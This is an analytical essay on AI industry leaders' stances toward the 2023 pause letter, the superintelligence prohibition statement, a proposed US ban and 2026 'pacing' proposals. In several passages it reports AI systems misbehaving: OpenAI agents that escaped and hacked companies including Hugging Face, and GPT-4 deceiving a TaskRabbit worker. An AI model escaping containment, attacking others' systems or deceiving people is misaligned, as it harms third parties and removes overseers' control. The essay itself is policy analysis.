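At the VivaTech conference in Paris on 16 June 2023, Musk said he "didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause" but had wanted to say "for the record" that there should be one. Mollman (2023) reported in *Elon Musk 'didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause* that he also repeated his call for strong regulation.

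On a charitable reading, Musk sincerely wanted a pause, expected to be ignored, and chose to compete because others would build the technology anyway. If so, he would probably have warned about AI before he had a commercial reason to, and supported restrictions that would also bind his own company. On a cynical reading, he wanted to slow his rivals while he caught up. In that case, he would probably have prepared his company before signing, kept quiet about it, and lost interest in halting AI development once he had a leading model.

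Musk had registered the company in Nevada and started to recruit before the labs could have refused to pause, so their refusal can't be what made him decide to compete. The remaining charitable explanation is that he expected them to refuse and prepared for it. His June remark fits this explanation, but by then his plans were public and he needed an explanation of this kind.

The remark also fits poorly with the cynical reading, because someone who thinks nobody will agree to a pause cannot expect to gain much time from one. But signing had no downside for him, so even a small chance of delaying OpenAI or embarrassing Altman could have made it worthwhile.

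The evidence of secrecy is mixed. Musk did not mention X.AI when the letter came out, and readers who saw his name near the top might have judged the appeal differently had they known about the company. OpenAI also alleged that a few weeks later his personal lawyer demanded confidential documents from it without disclosing that Musk was "building a competitor in secret", and that Musk first announced xAI publicly on 12 July. This account overstates the secrecy, because Musk had publicly registered the company in his own name and announced on national television that he planned to compete, less than three weeks after the letter reached the press.

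Musk's decision to compete does not help decide between the readings. In the earlier example with two labs, a lab that would much prefer a joint pause still does better by racing if the other lab races. Someone who sincerely wanted everyone to stop could therefore have built xAI once it was clear that nobody would. Building it would be inconsistent with signing only if he had promised to stop alone, which the letter did not ask him to do.

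Musk's later conduct is more informative, because by then restraint would have held back his own company. In August 2024 he backed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow safety plans. OpenAI opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. The bill would have covered xAI's future models, so his support is evidence that he wanted regulation even when it applied to him. But it would not have stopped anyone from training a model that met its safety requirements. In the same year, according to OpenAI's counterclaims, xAI built a supercomputer called Colossus, with 100,000 Nvidia chips, in about three months. Grok 3, which xAI trained there and released in February 2025, used far more compute than GPT-4.

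Musk was probably sincere about the danger and also glad of anything that might slow OpenAI, and neither motive required him to slow down himself. His signature is decent evidence that he thought a general pause would be good, but almost no evidence that he would have made sacrifices for one.

### The letter in court

Musk sued OpenAI in February 2024, withdrew the case in June and filed another in federal court in August, accusing the company of betraying its non-profit mission. The letter came up at least twice in the federal case. OpenAI's lawyers first asked him about it in a deposition that Particle's *Musk Deposition Alleges ChatGPT Was Tied to Suicides* dates to September 2025. TechCrunch's *Musk bashes OpenAI in deposition, saying 'nobody committed suicide because of Grok'* reported that during this questioning he attacked OpenAI's safety record and said that people had apparently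 killed themselves because of ChatGPT but that nobody had because of Grok. Particle noted that the claims against ChatGPT remained unproven in court. Even if true, they concern products already on sale, which the letter did not cover.

The trial opened in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. William Savitt, a lawyer for OpenAI, asked Musk why he had not disclosed xAI when he signed. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* reports that Musk answered that it was "just an open, non-binding letter" with hundreds of other signers. That explains why he had no legal duty to disclose the company, but not why he chose to say nothing, and it is hard to reconcile with the letter's urgent tone. The same coverage reports that Musk signed shortly before he incorporated xAI, but the Nevada filing shows that the company already existed when he signed, which makes Savitt's question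 harder to answer.

Savitt also asked Musk what he knew about OpenAI's safety procedures. Musk replied that OpenAI could not be safe because it sought to make a profit, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). By that standard xAI could not be safe either, since OpenAI's counterclaims describe xAI as for-profit from the day Musk incorporated it.

The jury did not have to decide whether Musk had meant his warning. Seetharaman, Bensinger and colleagues (2026) reported that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to let his lawyers introduce testimony about the dangers of AI. She told them she found it "ironic" that Musk was building a company in the same field despite those risks. According to Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026), she added that there might be a trial about those dangers one day, but "That is not this trial". Her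 remark about irony was a comment to the lawyers, not a finding about Musk's motives.

Musk has contested OpenAI's wider account of those motives. In a formal answer in August 2026, he denied that he had been "incensed" when he left OpenAI's board in 2018 and accused the company of inequitable conduct of its own, according to MLex's *Musk replies to Altman's US counterclaims about OpenAI breakup, other disputes* (2026).

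### The statements he did not sign

Musk did not sign the extinction statement, and he does not seem to have commented on it. He is unlikely to have objected to its content, because seventeen days after its release he warned the VivaTech audience of "potentially a catastrophic outcome" if people were careless in creating AI far smarter than any human. He was not on bad terms with the organisers either, since Dan Hendrycks, the head of the Center for AI Safety, became an adviser to xAI when it launched six weeks after the statement. Musk may have seen no need to sign, or nobody may have asked him.

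Musk's absence from the superintelligence statement matters more. The Future of Life Institute counted no signers from xAI, and Musk does not seem to have explained why he didn't sign. In 2023 he signed the pause letter to put his view on the record, even though he expected everyone to ignore it. He could have done the same in October 2025, when a prohibition was at least as unlikely. But by then he ran a company that was competing to build the most capable AI, and signing would have meant opposing its plans. His absence is the best single piece of evidence for the cynical reading, but it is not conclusive, because a prohibition with no end date is a much bigger demand than a six-month pause, and someone could sincerely want the pause without the prohibition.

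Musk, by then head of SpaceXAI, endorsed Amodei's essay on pacing in September 2026. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, called this a shock because Musk "had pointedly not joined previous industry-wide calls for any kind of slowdown". That is wrong, since Musk was among the most prominent signers of the 2023 letter, as Kahn reported the day it reached the press. Berkowitz's description fits only Musk's response to the 2025 statement.

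### Emad Mostaque

Emad Mostaque signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement as chief executive of Stability AI, which helped create the image generator Stable Diffusion. Unlike Musk in March 2023, he already ran a company that trained and released AI models. But none of its models was close to GPT-4, so the pause would not have stopped his work either. Three weeks after the letter reached the press, Stability AI released its first StableLM language models, small enough to run on a single good graphics card.

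Mostaque signed the letter but wrote on Twitter that he did not think a six-month pause was the best idea, though he hoped the letter would start a useful discussion. Musk signed without expecting anyone to pause, and neither man had a training run that the letter would have stopped.

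## How company heads responded to the call for a prohibition

No head of a leading American or British AI company signed the superintelligence statement in October 2025, and none seems to have answered it publicly. The best evidence of their views is what they wrote about superintelligence for other purposes. Most of the public argument against the statement came from people outside the companies, especially Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

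Emad Mostaque, who had left Stability AI by then, and Zhang Peng of Z.ai signed the call, according to a newsletter the Future of Life Institute sent soon after the launch. Mostaque is the only prominent AI executive known to have signed all three documents.

### Invitations and silence

Tegmark mentioned his letters to the American chief executives when O'Brien asked whether he had approached Musk again, so Musk presumably received one. Tegmark said he sympathised with the executives, who felt "an irresistible pressure to keep going". He does not seem to have published the letters, and it is unclear whether anyone wrote back.

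O'Brien described the statement as aimed at companies such as Google, OpenAI and Meta but quoted no reply from them. Neither AFP's launch-day report nor SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025) included a reply, and none of these reporters mentioned asking the companies for comment. Dupré, in *Hundreds of Power Players, From Steve Wozniak to Steve Bannon*, called Altman's silence "striking" because he had signed earlier warnings about AI. The public record does not show why he or the others kept quiet.

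The statement's website may have given some visitors the impression that company heads had responded. According to Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development*, it displayed comments by Altman, Amodei, Suleyman and Musk, none of whom had signed. Gizmodo quoted Altman's warning that superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", but he wrote that in 2015, before OpenAI existed, so it doesn't show what he thought of a prohibition ten years later.

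### What the companies wrote about superintelligence

Zuckerberg had set out his position in a short public letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, in July 2025, three months before the launch. He wrote that superintelligence was "in sight" and that Meta wanted to give everyone a personal version they could use to pursue their own goals. He acknowledged new safety concerns and said Meta would have to be careful about which models it let anyone download. He did not propose a test that Meta would have to pass or an outside body to judge one.

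Zuckerberg would give the public a say by letting each person decide how to use superintelligence. This differs from what the Future of Life Institute wanted, since being free not to use it does little for someone who thinks it should not exist.

OpenAI and Microsoft published their plans on 6 November 2025, fifteen days after the call's launch. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks* reported that OpenAI called for global safety standards, testing before deployment and international cooperation. OpenAI wrote in its post, *AI progress and recommendations*, that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems "without being able to robustly align and control them". It also raised the possibility of the whole field slowing down as it approached recursive self-improvement.

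OpenAI's rule is close to the first condition in the superintelligence statement, but it applies at a later stage. A company following it could build a superintelligent system before finding out whether anyone could control it, whereas the institute wanted a scientific consensus before anyone built one. The difference matters because a system can do harm before its developer releases it, as OpenAI's escaped agents showed.

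OpenAI suggested that developers work closely with governments on superintelligence, but it did not ask for any government to have the power to refuse permission. Altman had been more supportive of that power in 2023, when he asked the Senate for a licensing agency. By 2025 he was telling Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025). The institute grades OpenAI on safety and often criticizes it, but Altman's two positions are hard to reconcile.

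Suleyman announced a team at Microsoft to build what he called *humanist superintelligence*. He described very capable systems that would serve people and concentrate on particular problems, such as medical diagnosis, with limits on their autonomy. Such a system might not meet the institute's definition of superintelligence, because an AI that outperformed every doctor could still be worse than people at most other things. So Suleyman could perhaps have signed the call and kept much of his programme. But under his plan, Microsoft would decide whether its systems had stayed within the limits, and the public would have no power to stop them.

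The other executives spoke more about the pace of AI development than about superintelligence. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the office of Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, quoted Musk as saying in December 2025 that AI gave him nightmares and that, given the power, he would "certainly slow down AI and robotics". Two months later, Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did too. Sanders was collecting support for a halt to new data centres, so his staff had every reason to choose the remarks that best supported his case. Neither Musk nor Amodei was talking about a prohibition, and Pichai does not seem to have commented on one.

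Hassabis and Amodei made more definite proposals in July 2026. Hassabis proposed a standards body that the AI industry would pay for and the federal government would oversee, according to *AI's manifesto war* (Axios, 2026). Its reviews would be voluntary at first but could later become binding rules on access to the most powerful systems. Amodei called for mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on chips.

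| Person and proposal | Proof of safety before building? | Who would judge? | What say would the public get? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zuckerberg, July 2025 | No | Meta | Each person chooses how to use it |
| Altman's OpenAI, November 2025 | No; control needed before deployment | Developers, in cooperation with governments | No vote on whether to build it |
| Suleyman, November 2025 | No; limits on autonomy and scope | Microsoft | None specified |
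| Hassabis, July 2026 | No; tests before release | A standards body under federal oversight | Only through elected government |
| Amodei, July 2026 | No; mandatory tests, but no halt to building | Not the company alone, since tests would be mandatory | Only through elected government |

All five executives' proposals are closer to the statement's first condition, scientific agreement that superintelligence is safe, than to its second, public support. Someone who accepts mandatory tests could move them to an earlier stage without changing much else. But none of the five proposed letting the public refuse superintelligence even after scientists had agreed that it was safe.

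### Whether a law could define superintelligence

Ball made his case at length in a debate with Tegmark, which The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence* published with a transcript. His main objection was that a prohibition would require a law that defines superintelligence. He imagined an AI that had solved the outstanding problems of mathematics, made a century of progress in some sciences in five or ten years, and was a better programmer and legal reasoner than any person. Ball expected something like it by about 2030 and thought it could exist without threatening anyone's control of the world, but a law against superintelligence might well ban it.

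He also predicted that regulators, faced with this uncertainty, would allow GPT-6 but ban GPT-7 as too frightening. The pause letter's threshold had the same weakness.

Tegmark answered that the law would not need to mention superintelligence. Congress could require a company to convince independent experts that a powerful system would not, for example, escape human control or teach terrorists to make biological weapons. Regulators of medicines and nuclear reactors already work this way. A company that wants to build a reactor must first calculate the risk of a meltdown and, as Tegmark described the rule, show that it is below one in 10,000 years.

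Tegmark's main example was thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects. He said it had harmed more than 100,000 American babies, which is badly wrong. The US Food and Drug Administration never approved thalidomide at the time, and most of the roughly 10,000 affected children were born in Europe and other places where doctors could prescribe it. The true history supports his argument better than his version does, because the American regulator prevented a disaster by asking for better evidence of safety before the drug went on sale.

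Ball replied that Tegmark was now describing a licensing system, and later remarked that Tegmark had spent little time defending the statement itself. Ball was right, because under a licensing law a company could build superintelligence as soon as it convinced the experts, whatever the public thought. Altman had asked for something similar in 2023, though with tests mainly before release, so he would have found it much harder to ignore a statement that called for licensing.

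Ball had doubts about licensing too. Aviation regulators ask a manufacturer for specific facts about a plane's parts, such as the chemistry of a turbine blade, rather than proof that the plane will never crash. Nobody has a comparable list for a general-purpose AI. He also feared that the regulator's powers would grow until, for instance, it refused licences to models that would put people out of work. Established businesses and professions could then use the law to keep out competition.

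The first worry is a poor argument against a prohibition. The institute would answer that if engineers cannot say what would make a superintelligent system safe, they should not build one yet. The second worry is realistic, but Congress could reduce it by limiting the regulator's authority to catastrophic harm.

In an earlier exchange that thezvi recounted, Tegmark pointed out that people called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that a ban on child labour is far easier to carry out. An inspector can check a factory worker's age, but a developer may not know what a model can do until after training. Still, Tegmark's example shows that a demand can be reasonable before its supporters have drafted the law.

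### Whether anyone could meet the conditions

DebateUS's *Debating Superintelligence*, a guide for student debaters, argues that the prohibition would in effect be permanent because nobody could clearly meet either the scientific or the public condition. A commenter on thezvi's post asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met both.

The institute's own poll suggests that the condition of public support would be hard but not impossible to meet. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30 per cent of American adults thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, while another 34 per cent would accept it once developers had shown that it was safe and controllable. Transformer's publisher receives money from the institute. If evidence of safety won over all of the second group, the firm opponents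 would still be a minority, but the institute has never said how much support would count as "strong".

Ball objected to the scientific condition because researchers have to build at least large parts of a system to learn whether it is safe. He said he would have stayed silent if the institute had simply called for superintelligence never to be built, rather than for a ban "until proven safe". Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI employee who signed, was surprised by the objection, since he assumed the organisers had added the conditions to win over people like Ball.

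Ball is probably right that no amount of theory would settle the matter. But the statement would leave systems short of superintelligence legal, and researchers could learn a lot from those. Amodei's view of how much current models can teach researchers supports the institute on this point. The last step, predicting from weaker systems how a much stronger one will behave, is the difficult one. Thezvi, who signed, did not think anyone could ever prove a superintelligence safe, and would have accepted a risk low enough for the benefits to justify it.

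Ball also worried that if the law let only an approved group build experimental systems for research, that group would have a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world, perhaps as part of a cartel of governments. He described a possible future in which a few people control AI, a protected middle class lives off legal privileges, and everyone else has little power. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, endorsed Ball's criticism and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter.

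This is a serious objection to some ways of enforcing a prohibition, but a weaker one to the prohibition itself, because a government could refuse permission to everyone, including its own laboratories. Many countries ban human cloning without having given any world body a monopoly on it. The company heads' race could also end with a few people in control of superintelligence, so Ball would need to show that a prohibition makes this outcome more likely.

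### Foreign rivals and lost benefits

Ball doubted that governments could agree on a worldwide ban, and without one a foreign developer could carry on. Tegmark replied that the Chinese Communist Party would never let a company build something that could overthrow it. As evidence, he cited Musk's account of warning senior Chinese officials in spring 2023 that a superintelligence would end up running their country. Tegmark added that China issued its first AI regulations within about a month. China already had rules on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media by then, so the story is weak evidence that Musk's warning had an effect. Tegmark's general point is more plausible, but it depends on Chinese leaders recognising the danger in time.

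Ball was less concerned about losing to China than about the chance that a new regulatory regime would "stave off" many good things that nobody can yet foresee. Tegmark answered that the prohibition would leave most of the benefits available, such as self-driving cars and AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. He said it would be better to build superintelligence safely in 20 years than to sprint to it in three.

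How much the world would lose from a prohibition depends on how it treats systems between these two extremes. AlphaFold does one thing and is clearly a tool. The AI system Ball imagined, which would be a mathematician, scientist and programmer, could bring enormous benefits, but it is unclear whether Tegmark would count it as a tool or as a superintelligence. If the law banned it, the world would lose far more than Tegmark's examples suggest.

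Ball preferred to let developers release new systems and courts award damages for any harm, then turn the lessons into standards over the next decade or so. He accepted that these standards might come after superintelligence. He conceded that lawsuits cannot deal with the largest disasters, since a pandemic that did $100 trillion of damage would bankrupt OpenAI and leave nearly all the victims uncompensated. For such cases he favoured narrow controls, such as checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

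Tegmark agreed that learning from accidents had worked for fire and cars. He argued that this approach fails when even one accident would be unacceptable, which is why nobody is allowed to buy a hydrogen bomb, even if they promise to be careful. So he and Ball disagreed mostly about how likely such an accident is. Tegmark put the chance of losing control of superintelligence above 90 per cent if governments left it unregulated. Ball put the chance of doom at a small fraction of 1 per cent, though he later wrote that he had made the figure up on the spot because he did not take the concept seriously.

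Ball had changed his mind about AI risk before. He opposed SB 1047, California's 2024 AI safety bill, because he was not convinced that the next models would be dangerous. Then OpenAI released o1, which reasoned through problems step by step and did much better in biology and computer security. The following year, Ball supported a narrower California law. His example shows that evidence can persuade a sceptic, but this is reassuring only if the evidence comes before an accident.

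### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced a bill to prohibit superintelligence on 3 September 2026 and unveiled it on 23 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban, and noted that OpenAI released its Astra model on the day of the announcement.

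The bill would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence, and it would pause work on other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing advanced systems and get approval before releasing them, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, listed penalties of up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence already built.

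The bill supplies much of the detail that the institute's statement lacked, but it is also stricter. The statement would lift the prohibition once scientists and the public were satisfied. The bill sets a condition for ending its pause on other advanced AI, but its ban on superintelligence is permanent unless Congress changes the law.

The bill's definition is also broader than the institute's. According to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, the bill would cover any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It would also cover any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, regardless of its other abilities. The institute's threshold was AI that significantly outperforms *all* humans at *essentially all* cognitive tasks.

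Some executives had already described their technology in terms close to the first definition. In late July 2026 Musk said, "AI is already superhuman at many things. We are in the Singularity," according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). Altman had said much the same on a podcast that month and added, "I've been waiting for this my whole life."

The bill would also ban systems with certain "precursor" traits, which Casar said include the ability to deceive humans, help design weapons of mass destruction, or modify their own functions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objected that, by the sponsors' account, AI already in use has such traits. The objection is strong, because GPT-4 deceived a TaskRabbit worker in a 2023 test, and a literal reading of the deception trait could therefore cover a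 model older than either of the institute's appeals. Ball had predicted that a legal definition would cover far more than the systems its drafters feared, and this one seems to.

Sanders presented the bill as a way to hold companies to their own promises. His office quoted Meta's pledge to "stop development" and OpenAI's to "halt further development" if their systems became too dangerous without adequate safeguards. Anthropic had made a similar commitment in 2023. But each company had promised to stop if its own assessment found a serious danger. The bill would go much further than enforcing those promises, because it would take that judgement away from the companies.

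No chief executive of a frontier AI company seems to have commented publicly on the bill. Casar said that some people, including in the tech industry, had objected to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement, but he did not name them. Hassabis and Amodei had made the same objection to earlier proposals. Casar was unimpressed by voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk, saying this "is not how this works in any other industry".

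Some of the companies' employees endorsed the bill, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thought the results could be very good or terrible, and that people "shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking only for himself, thought the current path would most likely end in an existential catastrophe.

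According to the same report, the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. President Trump told the United Nations that week that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Even the Alliance for Secure AI, which wants an enforceable agreement between the United States and China, praised the sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach".

In November 2026 Casar named a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, as a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason. Instead of defining superintelligence, lawmakers would have to decide how much AI may contribute to AI research. Ball had argued in his debate with Tegmark that people have always used general-purpose technologies to improve those same technologies, such as iron tools to make better iron. Tegmark replied that a human had always been in the loop and had kept the process slow. A law based on his distinction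 would have to specify which decisions a human must still make.

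## Slowing down without stopping: what executives accepted in 2026

By the end of November 2026, Altman, Hassabis, Amodei and Musk had all endorsed pacing, and six American companies had signed a safety accord with President Trump. Only Anthropic had announced a delay to a training run as part of this, and earlier in the year it had given up its promise to pause.

### What pacing means

Pacing, unlike a pause or a prohibition, lets companies keep training ever more capable models, but more slowly. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines it as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AIs above a specified capability level. A long pause would also fit that definition, but Amodei ruled it out in his September essay, writing that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

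"Pacing" can mean very different amounts of restraint. Suppose a dangerous level of capability is twelve months away at the current speed. The six-month pause that the 2023 letter asked for would delay it by six months. Halving the speed would delay it by twelve months, but cutting the speed by a tenth would delay it by only about 40 days. An executive who endorses pacing without giving a number could mean either reduction.

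Supporters of pacing also disagree about whether it means slowing down or just not speeding up. In a comparison included in thezvi's post *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the AI policy researcher Daniel Eth likened a pause to braking and pacing to not adding a rocket engine. On his reading, companies could keep improving their models at today's speed as long as they did not let AI systems take over the research and multiply its pace. Amodei went further in September and called for slower progress.

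### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised that if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, it would stop training more capable ones until the safeguards caught up. The promise did not depend on what competitors did, and Anthropic dropped it in February 2026.

Anthropic's main reason was similar to the one Hassabis gave for not signing the pause letter. It argued that if one developer stopped while others carried on with weaker safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. The company also said it had proved hard to judge whether a model had crossed its thresholds, because tests often could not show clearly whether the model was dangerous. And it thought some safeguards it had planned for later models would be very hard for one company to achieve alone,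 at a time when American politics had turned against regulation.

The first reason fits the earlier example of two labs, where a lab that stops alone loses a lot and barely reduces the risk. The second is weaker, because a cautious company could decide to stop if nobody can tell whether a model is dangerous. The old promise had also given Anthropic a strong incentive to have its safeguards ready on time, even if it never had to stop.

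Anthropic kept a narrower commitment, to delay development if its leaders thought both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. In June it added the conditional pause described earlier.

OpenAI had still pledged that if its models reached the "critical" threshold in its safety policy, it would pause development on its own until it had better controls. In an accident in July, its agents escaped and hacked companies including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that several outside experts thought the incident might have crossed that threshold. OpenAI briefly paused some of its training but had not confirmed whether the models had reached the threshold. The pledge is weak because OpenAI itself decides whether it applies.

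### The July statement

On 28 July 2026, employees of the frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They wrote that competition discouraged every company and country from slowing down alone, and that the world had no tools for slowing everyone at once. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

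The signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but want the option of one.

More than 1,200 people signed. Thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduced a count by Andrew Trask, who compared the signatures with the number of staff that LinkedIn listed for each company:

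| Company | Signers | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Only fifteen current employees of these companies had signed the superintelligence statement. The July statement made a much milder request, and employees could sign it without opposing their employers. Anthropic supported it the day it came out and noted that its chief executive, Amodei, had signed. He is the only head of a frontier company among the prominent signers that thezvi named. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's, Shengjia Zhao, also signed, but hardly anyone from Musk's company did.

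Dean Ball, the most prominent critic of the superintelligence statement, had become OpenAI's head of strategic futures, and he also signed the July statement. According to thezvi, he did not know whether or when AI development would need to slow down, but thought it would be negligent not to have a plan for that. Signing was consistent with his earlier criticism, since he had objected to banning something nobody could define, and the July statement did not call for a ban.

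OpenAI also endorsed the statement, writing that "at some point in the future" AI progress might accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. The company had used the words "at some point" about limiting compute in February 2023, and more than three years later it still described the need for restraint as a future one.

Altman went a little further in person. The next day, he told reporters at the Capitol that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials and that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording, Axios reported. On a podcast he said, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development," to give society time to protect itself against new capabilities. He does not seem to have said what OpenAI would do if the government declined to help.

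Noahpinion's *should we pace ai self improvement* found three claims in the statement: that the companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be seriously risky, and that building the option to slow down is a good response. The third is much easier to accept than a call to slow down immediately, because companies give up little unless they use the option. But the option is useful only if someone decides when to use it, and the signers didn't propose who would decide or what would trigger a slowdown. The pause letter, by contrast, lacked a clear rule for ending the pause.

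Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, called the statement "decent by the standards of 2024". He wanted it to say that society might need the option to *stop* before automated research accelerated out of control. Thezvi agreed with Soares's version but thought, probably rightly, that many people would not have signed a statement containing the word "stop". He praised the choice of "pace" over "pause", "slowdown" or "shutdown". The extinction statement made a similar trade in 2023, and the new statement has a similar weakness, because someone who would accept a slowdown of a few per cent could sign the same sentence as someone who wanted to halve the speed.

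A commenter on thezvi's post made a different criticism, arguing that employee letters work when they pressure management, as when OpenAI's staff demanded Altman's return in 2023, but that this one was addressed to a government with little interest in international bodies. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had become chief scientist of Thinking Machines, seems to have seen the problem. He signed, but added that he wanted the labs to start designing the tools voluntarily before the government got involved.

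### Amodei's three steps

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, a few days after Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, quit and accused the industry of gambling with people's lives. The essay made a stronger demand than the July statement: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind over the summer.

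The first was recursive self-improvement. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the start of summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to help build the next generation of AI. The second was the Hugging Face incident, which made him fear much worse damage from more capable agents within 6 to 12 months. Similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic, so he urged every frontier company to act as if this one had happened to it.

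The two reasons support each other, because misaligned agents are more dangerous if the next generation arrives before anyone has understood the last one. Nolan reports that Hugging Face, the victim in this case, found and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to OpenAI's own tests.

Amodei did not say how much slower progress should be, but his figures allow a rough estimate. He hoped to gain an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities. If the agents he feared count as critical and were 12 months away, gaining one year would mean halving the speed of progress. If they were six months away, gaining two years would mean cutting it by four-fifths. Such a drastic slowdown is hard to reconcile with his assurance that progress "will still seem fast", unless he expected AI progress to have become several times faster by then or had a later danger in mind.

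Amodei's first step was *embedded evaluators*, outside safety assessors with ongoing, employee-like access to an AI company. They would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its training methods as well as its finished models. He suggested METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, as an example. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and he asked governments to require it of the other frontier companies.

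Amodei's proposal to place evaluators inside Anthropic is his best answer to the critics of the pause letter, which asked for a verifiable pause without saying how anyone would verify it. Counting a company's chips does not reveal what it uses them for, but someone who works in the building and can read the records could probably find out. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal authority. Anthropic's evaluators could report a broken promise, but Amodei gave them no power to stop a training run, and a company that invites evaluators voluntarily can also ask them to leave.

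The second step was for frontier companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of AI progress. Amodei warned that some useful forms of cooperation were legally difficult and would need government support. Felstead (2026) had already written in June, in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated pause Anthropic was then discussing. Despite this legal difficulty, a company head can still ask the government for an exemption or support a law that slows everyone.

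The third step was an agreement between democratic and authoritarian governments, as far as possible. In November Amodei described this as cooperating with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls", the American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Those controls make cooperation somewhat harder, because Chinese officials have less reason to accept a slowdown proposed by a country that is already trying to slow them down. But they also give the United States something to offer, since China wants them lifted.

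There was a little progress on this step in September 2026, when the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, visited Washington and the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could help after an accident, but it does not slow AI development. By 2 October, Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

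Amodei's three steps are closer to the pause letter than his low opinion of it suggests. Like the signatories in 2023, he wanted verification, the participation of every important developer, and the help of governments, but he disagreed with them about the halt. He also let the steps proceed separately, so a company could begin with evaluators while governments were still arguing about China. This avoids a serious weakness of the letter, whose demands made most sense if every lab stopped at once.

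### Who agreed and who did not

Altman and Musk agreed with Amodei the same day (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). Hassabis also endorsed the essay. Musk wrote, "Dario is right," and repeated his view that human-level AI is a greater risk than nuclear weapons (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). Altman told OpenAI's employees that the company was considering slowing down.

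These replies were strikingly quick, given that the same men had spent three years explaining why slowing down was difficult. In July Altman had said that developers *may* have to pace AI, and less than seven weeks later he supported an essay's claim that they *must*. But agreeing did not require any of the three to do anything. Amodei had announced a new commitment for Anthropic, and the obvious response was to match it by inviting embedded evaluators into OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI. Agreeing that everyone should slow down is a much smaller commitment, especially for someone who expects the government not to act.

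Gibson reports that OpenAI had delayed the launch of its Astra model the week before the essay to strengthen its safeguards. OpenAI could still use the model internally during the delay. A developer can delay every product without slowing the use of AI to speed up AI research, which is the part that worries Amodei.

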